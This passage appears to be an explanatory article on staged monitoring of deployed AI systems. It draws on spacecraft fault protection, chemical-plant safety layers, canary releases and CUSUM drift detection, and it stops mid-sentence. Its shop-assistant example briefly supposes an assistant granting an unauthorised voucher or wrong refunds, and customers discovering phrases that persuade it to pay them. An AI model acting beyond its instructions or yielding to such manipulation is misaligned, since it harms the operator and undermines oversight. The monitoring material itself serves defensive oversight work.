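# Staged monitoring, fault localisation and escalation for deployed AI systems

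## What are the stages between a failure and its repair?

Testing cannot cover everything that real users will do with an AI system once it is deployed, so somebody has to watch the system while it runs and fix it when it goes wrong. Staged monitoring divides that work into five steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (finding where), diagnosis (working out why), correction (repairing it) and escalation (deciding who else has to know or act). The division is much older than today's AI. The computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis combined error detection, fault diagnosis and recovery in a single concept of the fault-tolerant system in 1967, and most of the vocabulary comes from his field and from the engineers who look after spacecraft and industrial plants.

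### The parts of a deployed AI system

An online shop, for example, has a customer-support assistant that answers questions about orders and returns. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The shop rents the model from an AI company and adds its own parts around it. Customers may return goods within 30 days, and the assistant can pay refunds without approval. Six parts of this arrangement can go wrong.

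| Part | In the support assistant | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers, fixed in training, that turn input into output | The rented language model | A new version follows the refund rule less reliably |
| System prompt: standing instructions at the head of every conversation | Tone, the 30-day limit, when to hand over to staff | An edit drops the 30-day limit |
| Retrieved documents: text that software looks up and adds to the model's input | An index of help pages and policies | An old page with a 60-day limit stays in the index |
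| Tools: functions that the model can call | A refund tool that sends money to the customer's card | The tool accepts any purchase date |
| Serving stack: the servers, routing, compilers and sampling code that run the model | The AI company's machines | A routing fault cuts off the end of long inputs |
| Users' inputs | Customers' messages | A customer gives a false purchase date |

Published catalogues also include failures both inside and outside the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failures by whether they arise in the input before the model has produced anything, in the model's reasoning, or afterwards in tools and business rules. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) covers agents, which are systems where a model plans a task and calls tools on its own. It lists misunderstood goals, incomplete plans, invalid parameters, stale memory, and infrastructure changes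 outside the model.

The model may well cause fewer failures than the systems around it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) counts 155 faults in the infrastructure around agents (runtime environments, software dependencies, operational tooling), against 11 in the invocation of tools and 19 in access to external services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft cloud services that run language models. That result probably overrepresents conspicuous failures, because an incident log holds only what somebody noticed, and a crashed server is easier to notice than a wrong answer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to several model providers, argues that the most dangerous ones are overwhelmingly silent, with the server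 returning corrupted content under "200 OK", the web's standard code for success.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failure, error and fault, which are interchangeable in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

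Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and leaves the old policy page in the index. The old page is the fault. It can lie dormant for weeks, until a customer asks about a purchase 45 days old and the software fetches the old page instead of the new one. The model's input then contains the wrong limit, which is the error. The failure occurs when the assistant replies that the return is in time and the refund tool pays. If the purchase had been 25 days old, the same error would have done no harm, because both limits allow the refund. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach a user.

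The chain repeats from one system to the next. If a faulty server at the AI company garbles its output, the company's service has failed, and for the shop that failure is an external fault that starts a new chain. An external fault does damage only if the system has an internal fault that allows it to, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. For example, a customer's lie about the purchase date causes harm only if the refund tool fails to check the date.

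Someone could call the stale page, the missing date check or the editor's failure to delete the page the fault. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, accept that the answer depends on the viewpoint. A maintenance engineer and a developer will stop at different causes, and the concept of a fault exists to end a search for causes that could otherwise continue forever. A sensible working rule is to stop at a cause that someone available can change.

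All of this assumes that people can recognise a failure, as they can with a valve. If a controller commands a valve to open to 40 per cent and a sensor measures 55 per cent, the 15-point gap is a residual. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the international federation of control engineers, defines a residual as a fault indicator based on the deviation between measurements and computations from a model's equations. An engineer sets a limit for the residual, and a valve whose residual exceeds that limit has a fault.

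The wrongly paid refund is nearly as easy to judge, since two dates settle it. A harder case is a customer who writes that her parcel is late and that she needed it for a funeral. The assistant gives the correct tracking details in a cheerful tone and offers a ten per cent voucher that no instruction mentions. No equation gives the right reply, many replies would have been acceptable, and two supervisors could disagree about this one. Software testers have long called the difficulty of judging an output the oracle problem. Language models make it worse because the same input can produce different outputs, and because the specification is often a page of prose whose writers could not have foreseen the case. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such gaps by defining failure to include a service that complies with a specification that described the system's purpose inadequately. The voucher could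 therefore count as a failure, though the definition doesn't settle whether it does.

An operator who accepts that some answers will always be wrong also needs a limit on how frequent and how severe those errors can be. Avižienis and colleagues call it a dependability failure when a system's service failures exceed what is acceptable, which cannot be determined from a single conversation.

### From detection to escalation

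Detection means finding out whether anything is wrong. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) defines it as determining that something unexpected occurred. The evidence doesn't have to point to a cause. In the shop, it might be a complaint, a jump in the daily total of refunds, or low grades from a second model that reviews transcripts.

Localisation means finding which part, step or change is at fault. NASA calls this fault isolation and defines its result as a set of *possible* locations, at a level of detail engineers choose beforehand. Engineers can rebuild the index once they know the fault is somewhere in it, but to delete one bad page they need to know which page it is. They locate the fault by checking a record of what each part received and passed on, or by swapping one part for another in a trial run.

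Diagnosis identifies the kind of fault and its cause. Perhaps the shop's publishing software adds new pages to the index but never removes the ones they replace. If the shop misses this, it will delete one page and the failure will recur the next time a policy changes. Investigators need the history of changes and, ideally, a way to reproduce the failure. They often can't reproduce it, because most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

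Correction is any action that temporarily or permanently removes the fault or its effects. Deleting the page is a correction, and so is overriding it with a sentence in the system prompt. Engineers repeat their checks after a repair to confirm that the failure has stopped and that nothing else has broken.

Escalation means deciding who else must know about a case or make a decision on it, and passing it to a monitor that takes more resources to run, a person with more authority, or an outside body such as a regulator. This depends on how severe the case is and what the person or monitor currently handling it is allowed to do. Escalation can happen at any stage. For example, an employee who sees the assistant refund £9,000 for a kettle should call someone at once, before anyone has considered the index.

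The word "isolation" causes confusion because it has several meanings. NASA uses it for finding the possible locations of a fault, and IFAC for determining a fault's kind, location and time of detection. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell use it for physically or logically excluding a faulty component from further service. An engineer told to "isolate the refund tool" could therefore either investigate whether the tool is at fault or disconnect it. The unambiguous word for the disconnection is containment, which means keeping a fault from spreading or doing more harm. Containment does not depend on localisation. Switching off the refund tool stops the shop from losing money even though the fault is in the document index and nobody has found it.

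The most obvious reason to keep the stages separate is speed. NASA's handbook defines time to criticality as the time a failure's effects take to irrevocably compromise an objective of the system. If diagnosis takes longer than that, the response has to begin before diagnosis is finished. For example, if the assistant pays 20 wrong refunds an hour at £40 each, leaving the tool on during five hours of diagnosis costs the shop £4,000. Switching it off avoids that loss but makes customers with valid claims wait.

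The stages also differ in how much effort each case takes. Detection has to run on every conversation, so it must use few resources, whereas a skilled engineer can diagnose only a handful of cases a week. Monitor cascades save effort within detection in the same way, by using a light check to pick out suspicious cases for a more intensive one. The stages differ in certainty too. Records can establish that the shop refunded a 45-day-old purchase, but the explanation may always remain a hypothesis, particularly as system failures often have several coexisting faults behind them.

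Some corrections need no diagnosis. A rollback returns the system to an earlier saved state, whatever has gone wrong since. NASA requires that a spacecraft's safe mode, a reduced state it can hold while people investigate, protect it from dangers such as loss of power "regardless of the cause". Attempting a correction can also help with diagnosis, since an error that comes back after a retry was not caused by a passing fault. But a correction made without diagnosis may leave the fault in place. Avižienis and colleagues warn that if a system only compensates for errors, a gradual and eventually fatal loss of its reserves can go unnoticed.

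### Measuring detection

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a missed failure an unsignaled failure. *FailureAtlas* would call it silent, but Avižienis and colleagues use that word only for a system that delivers nothing. Three numbers measure how often each error happens.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and 100 of them contain a real failure. A monitor flags 80 of the failures, so its detection rate, or recall, is 80 per cent. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless conversations, so its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Staff then have 575 flagged conversations to read. The precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a real failure, is 80/575, or about 14 per cent, so most alarms are false even though the monitor flags few of the harmless conversations.

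The reason is that harmless conversations vastly outnumber failures. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the share of conversations that fail,

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the shop improves its assistant until only 10 conversations in 10,000 fail, the same monitor's precision drops to 1.6 per cent. The monitor works as well as before, but there are fewer failures to find. A precision figure therefore means little without the failure rate.

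Nobody running a live system knows the monitor's detection rate directly. The 20 missed failures are among the 9,425 conversations that the monitor did not flag, and a member of staff would have to read about 470 of those, on average, to find one failure.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who keep online services within reliability targets, adds two measures. Detection time is how long it takes to send a notification. Reset time is how long an alert keeps firing after the problem is fixed, and a long reset time can lead people to ignore alerts.

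### What practitioners report

The best survey of current practice with AI comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

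- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

All six divide monitoring by what to measure, but the participants' complaints concern every stage. For detection, they lacked reliable reference answers and agreed thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. Logs scattered across distributed infrastructure make failures harder to localise, and one participant wondered whether a harm could be traced back to its origin at all. Others did not know who was responsible for remedying incidents, or whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the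 same channel as an ordinary security flaw.

The Australian Government's *Monitor*, a short chapter of its technical standard for AI, counts intervention and incident response as parts of effective monitoring. At NIST's workshops, however, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" NIST took notes but made no recordings, so these remarks are near-verbatim. They show that practitioners face this basic gap, but not how many do.

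## How do spacecraft, chemical plants and online services stage their monitoring?

Some of NIST's participants could not say who may act when a monitor detects a possible problem. Spacecraft engineers put this in writing before launch, and the people who run refineries and large websites also write it down in their own ways. Their schemes differ mainly because they have different amounts of time to respond, and because engineers can restore an earlier version of a website but can't reverse the damage from a burst chemical reactor.

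### Spacecraft

Solar Orbiter, a European Space Agency probe launched in 2020, comes as close to the Sun as 0.28 times Earth's distance, where sunlight is about 13 times as strong as at Earth. A flat heat shield keeps most of the probe in shadow. Its designers allowed it to turn at most 6.5° away from the Sun, and any deviation above 2.3° may last no more than 50 seconds. The ground team can't be the first to respond, because a radio signal from there takes at least about six minutes to reach Earth and the Sun can block all contact for up to 76 days.

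The table *FDIR hierarchy* divides failure detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) into five levels. The general rule is to resolve a fault at the lowest level that can handle it. Suppose the fault is in a star tracker, a camera used to work out which way the probe is pointing from the positions of the stars. Solar Orbiter has two and runs one at a time.

At level 1, the tracker's built-in tests and internal software trigger a recovery within the unit, without any action by the central software on the main computer.

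Level 2 begins when the central software's own monitors show that the tracker isn't working properly or that a reading is out of limits. The software may then reconfigure the tracker or switch to the spare while the planned observations continue. It keeps a health value for each unit and lowers it in steps, so it can try a mild remedy before a drastic one. Once it marks a unit as failed, it won't select that unit again. Because one failure may push several readings out of limits, engineers have to tune the monitors so that it doesn't trigger several reconfigurations.

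The fault moves to level 3 when a local change can't guarantee the probe's safety, or when both the unit and its spare have failed. The central software sends an alarm to the reconfiguration module, a separate piece of hardware. Depending on the alarm, the module either reboots the main processor or switches to the backup processor and puts the probe into survival mode. If the danger is sunlight, the software turns the shield back towards the Sun before the reboot.

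Level 4 covers failures of the central software. A crashed program can't report its own crash, so other hardware sends the alarm directly to the reconfiguration module. The module then switches to the backup processor and enters survival mode without relying on that software.

Level 5 is the ground team, which handles whatever the probe could not resolve. The team has its own monitors and recovery procedures for returning the probe to normal operation.

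Responses at higher levels are cruder and require less knowledge of the fault. The software can swap the tracker only if it has identified the tracker as the cause, but it can enter survival mode once it detects that something is badly wrong. *Generic AOCS/GNC Techniques & Design Framework for FDIR* (Reggio, Bergner and Hirth, 2018), a study for the European Space Agency of the systems that steer spacecraft, turns this into a design rule. A "fail-safe" spacecraft, which stops work and protects itself, needs only detection, while a "fail-operational" one, which carries on with its mission, also needs localisation.

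Localising a fault takes extra equipment. If two thermometers disagree, one of them is wrong, but nothing shows which. A third can outvote the faulty one, so Solar Orbiter controls its heaters with the median of three sensors. When Reggio and colleagues redesigned the fault protection of EarthCARE, a European Earth-observation satellite, their method gave a different number of units from the original design for four types of equipment. They traced the differences to the original project's mixed approach to which faults it had to detect and which to localise.

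#### Safe mode and the override

Survival mode is Solar Orbiter's version of safe mode. The probe also has a mode called Safe, a later step in the return to normal operation. In Survival mode, the computer switches off everything that isn't essential, including the scientific instruments, but leaves the mass memory on. It also empties the timeline of stored commands, because restarting them halfway through could have unknown results.

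The probe then recovers in a fixed order. It first points the shield at the Sun, using thrusters, gyroscopes and simple Sun sensors. Next it switches to its reaction wheels, which turn the probe without burning fuel. Once the star trackers work again, it regains full control of its orientation and restores the link with Earth. If the link doesn't come back, the probe rotates slowly so that its antenna sweeps past the Earth, sending a carrier signal and a few tones instead of the usual data. Operators who receive that signal know that something has gone wrong, but they can't tell from it what the fault is.

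The designers also planned for faults in the fault protection itself. If it triggers repeatedly, rightly or wrongly, the computer loads a "last-chance" configuration that mostly uses the backup units. The computer takes default settings from permanent memory in case a saved setting caused the trouble, and it disables the fault protection so that nothing can disturb this configuration before the ground team steps in.

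A spacecraft may also need to abandon a repair already under way. *In situ method and system for autonomous fault detection, isolation and recovery*, a patent by Hanson, Fesq and Nguyen for the aerospace company TRW, describes a system that looks for the source of a fault, runs a recovery script and checks whether it worked. If it didn't, the system tries to undo the script's effects and runs another. When no scripts are left, the spacecraft enters safe mode if necessary, or carries on with reduced functions, and waits for ground controllers.

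A separate module runs alongside this loop and watches only for severe faults. When it detects one, it immediately puts the spacecraft into a safe state and interrupts any script in progress. Hanson and colleagues wanted a separate module because a recovery script can itself cause a severe fault, and a module that shared the scripts' logic might fail to stop them. They also suggest that ground operators should often review a severe fault before anything resets the override. Their patent doesn't show how well the design performed, but the reasoning applies to any automatic repair.

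NASA's *HR-37*, a requirement on potentially catastrophic faults, shows why an override is necessary. Its rationale is that engineers should narrow the cause to the smallest region the design allows before recovery starts. But according to its notes, nobody can detect or isolate every such fault in time.

These schemes have known gaps. Solar Orbiter's protection does not cover a second failure in the same unit or chain, or two failures in different places close together in time. It also depends on engineers having anticipated the fault. *Fault Detection Isolation and Recovery for LUMIO mission* (Gelmi, 2019) describes protection for a small lunar satellite, designed by listing how each component could fail, the effects of each failure and a possible remedy. Gelmi then injected failures from that list into a simulator, and the design could detect them and recover. This is a reasonable test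 of the logic, but it does not cover failures missing from the list. Even for the listed components, Gelmi left open how to localise faults in the star trackers and how to detect faults in the unit that measures rotation and acceleration.

### Chemical plants

The layers of protection in a chemical plant usually respond to the same physical danger, each at a more severe level than the last. For example, a reactor might normally run at a pressure of 10 bar, with a process control system continually opening and closing valves to keep it there. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator has to act. At 14 bar an automatic shutdown cuts off the feed, and at 16 bar a relief valve opens by mechanical force and lets the contents out through a safe route. Each layer can work before anyone has found out why the pressure is rising.

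Engineers estimate how much protection this gives with layer-of-protection analysis. They choose one scenario, such as a loss of cooling that could burst the reactor, and estimate how often the initial upset happens. They list the layers that could each stop the accident alone, and give each a probability of failure on demand, or the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the upset by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the accident. If that is higher than the company or its regulator tolerates, the engineers add a layer or improve one.

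Suppose the cooling fails once a year. The control system fails to compensate 1 time in 10, the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve for the moment, the frequency is

1 per year × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. A company with 1,000 such reactors should still expect one every ten years. A relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 would stretch the interval for a single reactor to a million years, at least on paper.

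The failure probability assumed for the operator is realistic. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 1 in 10 as the typical assumption for a well-designed system. It gives 1 in 100 at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

#### When two layers fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the control system and the operator's alarm both take their reading from one pressure sensor. If dirt blocks the sensor and it keeps reporting 10 bar, the control system makes no correction and the alarm stays silent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the sensor is behind every failure of both layers, the two are really one layer that fails 1 time in 10, and the result becomes

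1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year.

The accident is ten times as likely, although each layer, tested separately, is exactly as reliable as before.

Partial overlap also matters. Suppose only a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared sensor, so that it disables both layers in 1 upset out of 100. The chance that both fail is then about 1.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which gives one accident in 5,500 years. Adding more layers on the same sensor would help little, because the sensor would still disable all of them in 1 upset out of 100. Engineers therefore give a shutdown system its own sensors, and they can't count the control system as a protective layer in a scenario that begins with a fault in that system.

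No single plant has run long enough for anyone to check a figure like one in 10,000 years against experience. The figure's reliability depends on the argument for independence, which people can get wrong without noticing.

#### Alarm floods

The operator is the layer most likely to fail from the same cause as the plant. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. A vessel's outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing in with no way out. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds.

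The plant's alarms had signalled a problem many times over, but the operators had no way to find the closed valve among the faults it had caused. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, too many alarms, poor maintenance, and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, which could have been done without finding the valve.

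The usual standard for alarm rates is EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. It was first published in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a page for safety specialists, gives the guide's benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It adds that many hazardous plants would struggle to meet them. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the upper limit for an upset. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as a rate greater than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Under this definition, the flood ends when the rate falls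 below five in ten minutes.

Too many alarms on ordinary days also do harm, because people learn to ignore them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, more than double the 144 that one every ten minutes would produce, and 8,500 during one incident. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored them. For the operators, this was probably sensible most of the time, since anyone who investigated every alarm at that rate couldn't do anything else.

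The 1-in-10 failure probability used above for the operator assumes a well-designed alarm system. If the upset causes an alarm flood in which the operator is certain to miss the important alarm, that probability becomes 1, and the accident is expected once in 1,000 years, as with the shared sensor. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards*, an industry white paper, reports that some plants assign the operator an unrealistic failure probability even though their alarm rates exceed what the guidance calls manageable. It doesn't say how many plants do this.

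The remedy is mostly to remove alarms. HPOG wants operators to have enough time to act on each alarm and to know when the situation has returned to normal, without a stream of irrelevant alarms. If nobody can say what the operator should do when an alarm sounds, it is better to log the event instead.

### Online services

A large website runs on many interchangeable servers and receives a steady flow of requests, so its engineers can try a change on a few users before everyone gets it. This is called a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The engineers install the new version on a small share of the servers, often about 1 per cent, and send those servers an ordinary sample of the traffic. They compare error rates and response times with those of servers running the old version over the same period. If the new version does worse, they withdraw it. Otherwise, they extend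 it in steps, perhaps to 10 per cent of the servers, then half, then all.

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and 0.1 per cent of them normally fail. A new version has a bug that makes 5 per cent fail, and engineers need half an hour to notice. If they release it everywhere, 25,000 requests fail in that time. If they release it as a canary that receives only 1 per cent of requests, 250 of those requests fail, compared with about 5 under the old version.

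The canary also helps localise faults. Both groups of servers handle similar users at the same time of day over the same network, and they differ mainly in software version. If only the canary is failing, the change is the most likely cause, even if nobody yet knows which line of code is wrong. Solar Orbiter's engineers can't make this comparison because they have only one spacecraft.

But a canary misses small, rare or slow effects. If the bug raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, the canary in this example would record about 6 failures instead of the usual 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A memory leak that crashes servers after three days will pass a two-hour trial. A fault that affects only customers in one country will pass if the sample contains few of them. A canary also does little to detect faults that no release caused, such as a supplier's outage.

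Skipping the canary can cause widespread failures even when engineers react quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers around the world. By the time it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later promised staged releases, beginning with a canary.

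#### Rollback without a diagnosis

Many services automate the withdrawal. If the canary's error rate crosses a limit, software sends its traffic back to the old version and notifies an engineer, who can investigate once users are no longer affected. A spacecraft's safe mode follows the same order. Withdrawal works if the old version was sound and can still run. That isn't always the case, for example when the new version has rewritten a database in a format the old one can't read.

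On 1 August 2012, a rollback made a fault worse at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. The firm had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an obsolete function. When the market opened, orders sent to that server triggered the function, and it began to buy and sell shares without stopping. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which restored the obsolete function there and spread the fault to all eight. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

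Its staff acted on a reasonable but wrong guess about where the fault was. They could have halted all trading without locating the fault. The same difference between rolling back and stopping applies to AI systems, because the previous model or prompt may have its own faults.

#### On-call rotas and blameless reviews

Problems that automation can't settle go to the engineer on call. Team members take turns, usually for a day or a week at a time, and whoever is on duty must respond to alerts within minutes, at any hour. If nobody acknowledges an alert, the paging system calls a second person and then a manager. The engineer on call can normally roll back a release or divert traffic without asking anyone, because having to pass the problem to someone else would add delay.

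Google's engineers plan for at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because they estimate that each takes about six hours, including the repair, analysis and written report. The steady-state benchmark in EEMUA 191 would allow 72 alarms in the same period. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a plant alarm may need only a small adjustment while an incident needs an investigation. But both are based on how much a person can handle, and the monitoring is designed to stay within that limit.

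After a serious incident, the team writes a review with a timeline, the contributing causes and a list of changes, each with someone responsible for it. The review is "blameless", meaning that the team assumes people acted sensibly on the information they had. Engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that others most need. At Knight Capital, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Reviewers should ask why such an important warning arrived as routine email, since the firm can change how it sends warnings, rather than conclude that staff ignored the emails and recommend more attentive staff.

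### What a language model has in common with these systems

All of these schemes depend on someone having specified what is normal. The specification uses an angle of 2.3° for Solar Orbiter, a pressure of 12 bar for the reactor and an error rate for the website. Engineers can likewise set limits on crashes, response times and cut-off outputs in the serving stack around a language model. They can also check some of the model's own behaviour against rules, for example when it grants a refund on day 45 despite a 30-day limit. But there is no such specification for most of what a model writes, such as the cheerful reply about the late parcel.

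The schemes also need components that engineers can separate. The shop can replace its document index or switch off its refund tool, much as Solar Orbiter switches star trackers. It can't do this with the part of the model that handles refund dates, because the weights contain no spare for it. Running a second copy of the model protects against a broken server but not against a fault from training, which both copies share. A different model can serve as a spare, but it will also change how the assistant handles everything else. Canary releases avoid this difficulty because they compare whole versions without examining their internals, so they transfer well to language models wherever the shop can measure the difference it cares about.

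Known fault modes are harder to establish for language models. Catalogues of their failures exist, but they can't give a fixed failure rate, such as 1 in 100 for a shutdown valve. The rate depends on what users ask, and it can change overnight if they discover a phrase that persuades the assistant to pay them. Unlike a reactor's cooling pump, a fraudulent customer may deliberately look for the sequence of events most likely to defeat the safeguards.

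Whether the layers are independent depends on what the shop builds around the model. If a second language model reviews the assistant's conversations, the two may make correlated errors, and multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection. A check in the refund tool's code that rejects any purchase older than 30 days doesn't share the model's weaknesses, so it still works when a customer has misled the assistant. But the tool must take the purchase date from the shop's order database, because if it uses a date supplied by the model, the check depends on the model, like two safety layers in a chemical plant that rely on the same sensor.

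## How is a small drop in quality detected?

Suppose a change at the AI company makes the shop's assistant fail 13 conversations in 100 instead of 10. No server crashes and every reply arrives on time, so limits on crashes and response times won't detect the change. The shop could measure the drop directly if it knew which replies were wrong, but Rao and colleagues cite researchers who say that for live systems this information is often late, costly or missing. Engineers therefore watch other signals that tend to change when quality changes. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* calls these signals surrogates.

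### Signals the shop can watch

Customers' messages are easy to collect, and the shop can compare this week's with last month's by length, language or topic. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two distributions. If 60 per cent of last month's messages had fewer than 20 words and only 45 per cent of this week's do, the gap is at least 15 points. New kinds of input can lower quality even if the system hasn't changed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite systems for finding polyps in medical images that found fewer when the hospital or the lighting changed. But Christmas also changes what customers ask, often without lowering quality. Comparing messages also won't reveal a faulty server, because the fault doesn't change what customers write.

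The same test works on replies. *You've Changed* (2025) applied it to features as simple as word count and the share of long words, and could determine whether two batches of text from one service came from the same model.

A cheaper method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 addresses where ten companies serve language models. They compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation. This produced 37 suspected changes at seven companies. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change; two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of these checks costs about 14 cents, against $332 for asking the model 100 algebra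 questions every hour. But the method shows only that something changed, possibly for the better, and fewer than a quarter of the services they tried return the probabilities.

Proxy measures reflect quality more closely. The shop might count how often customers repeat a question or ask for a human. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of replies, their similarity to earlier ones, and business results such as sales.

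Some proxies barely fall, or even rise, while quality drops sharply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older language models in 100-turn conversations. The models had to keep track of, for example, a budget or warehouse stock, and every turn had an exact right answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 per cent in the first five turns to 8 per cent in the last twenty. Over the same turns, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its logical coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer each time. The shop's assistant could do the same with a misread purchase date.

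The shop can measure correctness directly with a fixed test set, a list of questions with known answers that it asks the model every day. Even an unchanged model scores differently from one run to the next, so the shop needs to know how much variation is normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this variation first and, when a test finds no change, stating how large a change it could have missed. A fixed test doesn't cover the questions customers have started asking since it was written. It can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a faulty group of servers handles 0.8 per cent of traffic, only one or two of 200 test questions would reach it.

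User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A participant at NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Customers also have little reason to report errors in their favour, such as a mistaken refund.

Finally, staff or a second model can grade a random sample of real conversations. This is the shop's most direct measure of quality, but somebody has to grade many conversations, and the grader can make mistakes.

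### A running test

Suppose staff grade 100 randomly chosen conversations a day, of which 10 normally fail. Chance alone will produce 13 or more failures on about one day in five, so a single day with 13 is little evidence of a drop in quality, but a month of such days would be strong evidence. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small excesses until chance is no longer a likely explanation for the total.

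The shop first chooses a decline worth detecting, here from 10 failures a day to 13, and takes the midpoint, 11.5. Each day it adds that day's failures to a running total and subtracts 11.5. If the total drops below zero, the shop resets it to zero, so that a good spring can't hide a bad summer. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, here 12. With *x* for the day's failures and *S* for the total,

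*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − 11.5).

| Day | Failures | Failures − 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 15 | +3.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 11 |
| 7 | 13 | +1.5 | 12.5: alarm |

No single day here is remarkable, since even 16 or more failures would happen by chance about one day in 25. For each new observation, the general version of the test adds the logarithm of the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before the change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this version to the steps of a model's reasoning. For daily counts like these, subtracting the midpoint is nearly equivalent.

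A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With a limit of 12, this test takes about 8 days on average to detect the rise to 13 failures, and gives a false alarm roughly once every eight months. Raising the limit to 15 adds about two days of delay and increases the time between false alarms to around 20 months. Such an increase is usually worthwhile, because the delay grows in proportion to the limit while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The shop could instead sound an alarm on any single day with 19 failures. False alarms would be about as frequent as with the limit of 12, but detecting the same decline would take about twice as long.

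CUSUM needs a healthy period to set the baseline of 10. In Şenol's conversations, accuracy began falling at the first turn, so the detectors had no such period. They also had too few answers. In simulations that started from 80 per cent accuracy, the smallest drop they could reliably detect was about 50 percentage points with one 100-turn conversation and 10 points with 18 conversations pooled.

Scoring outputs more accurately can help more than improving the test applied to the scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to find the point in a text where a model starts making things up. Each detector was set to give one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The best detector needed 11.5 tokens after that point to detect the change, while a simple one needed 30.8. About two-thirds of the improvement came from scoring each token more accurately.

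### How many answers to grade

A fault that affects only some of the servers is harder to detect, because the healthy ones dilute it. Suppose a healthy service succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and a faulty pool of servers on 60 per cent. To compare two groups of answers with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number to grade in each group is about

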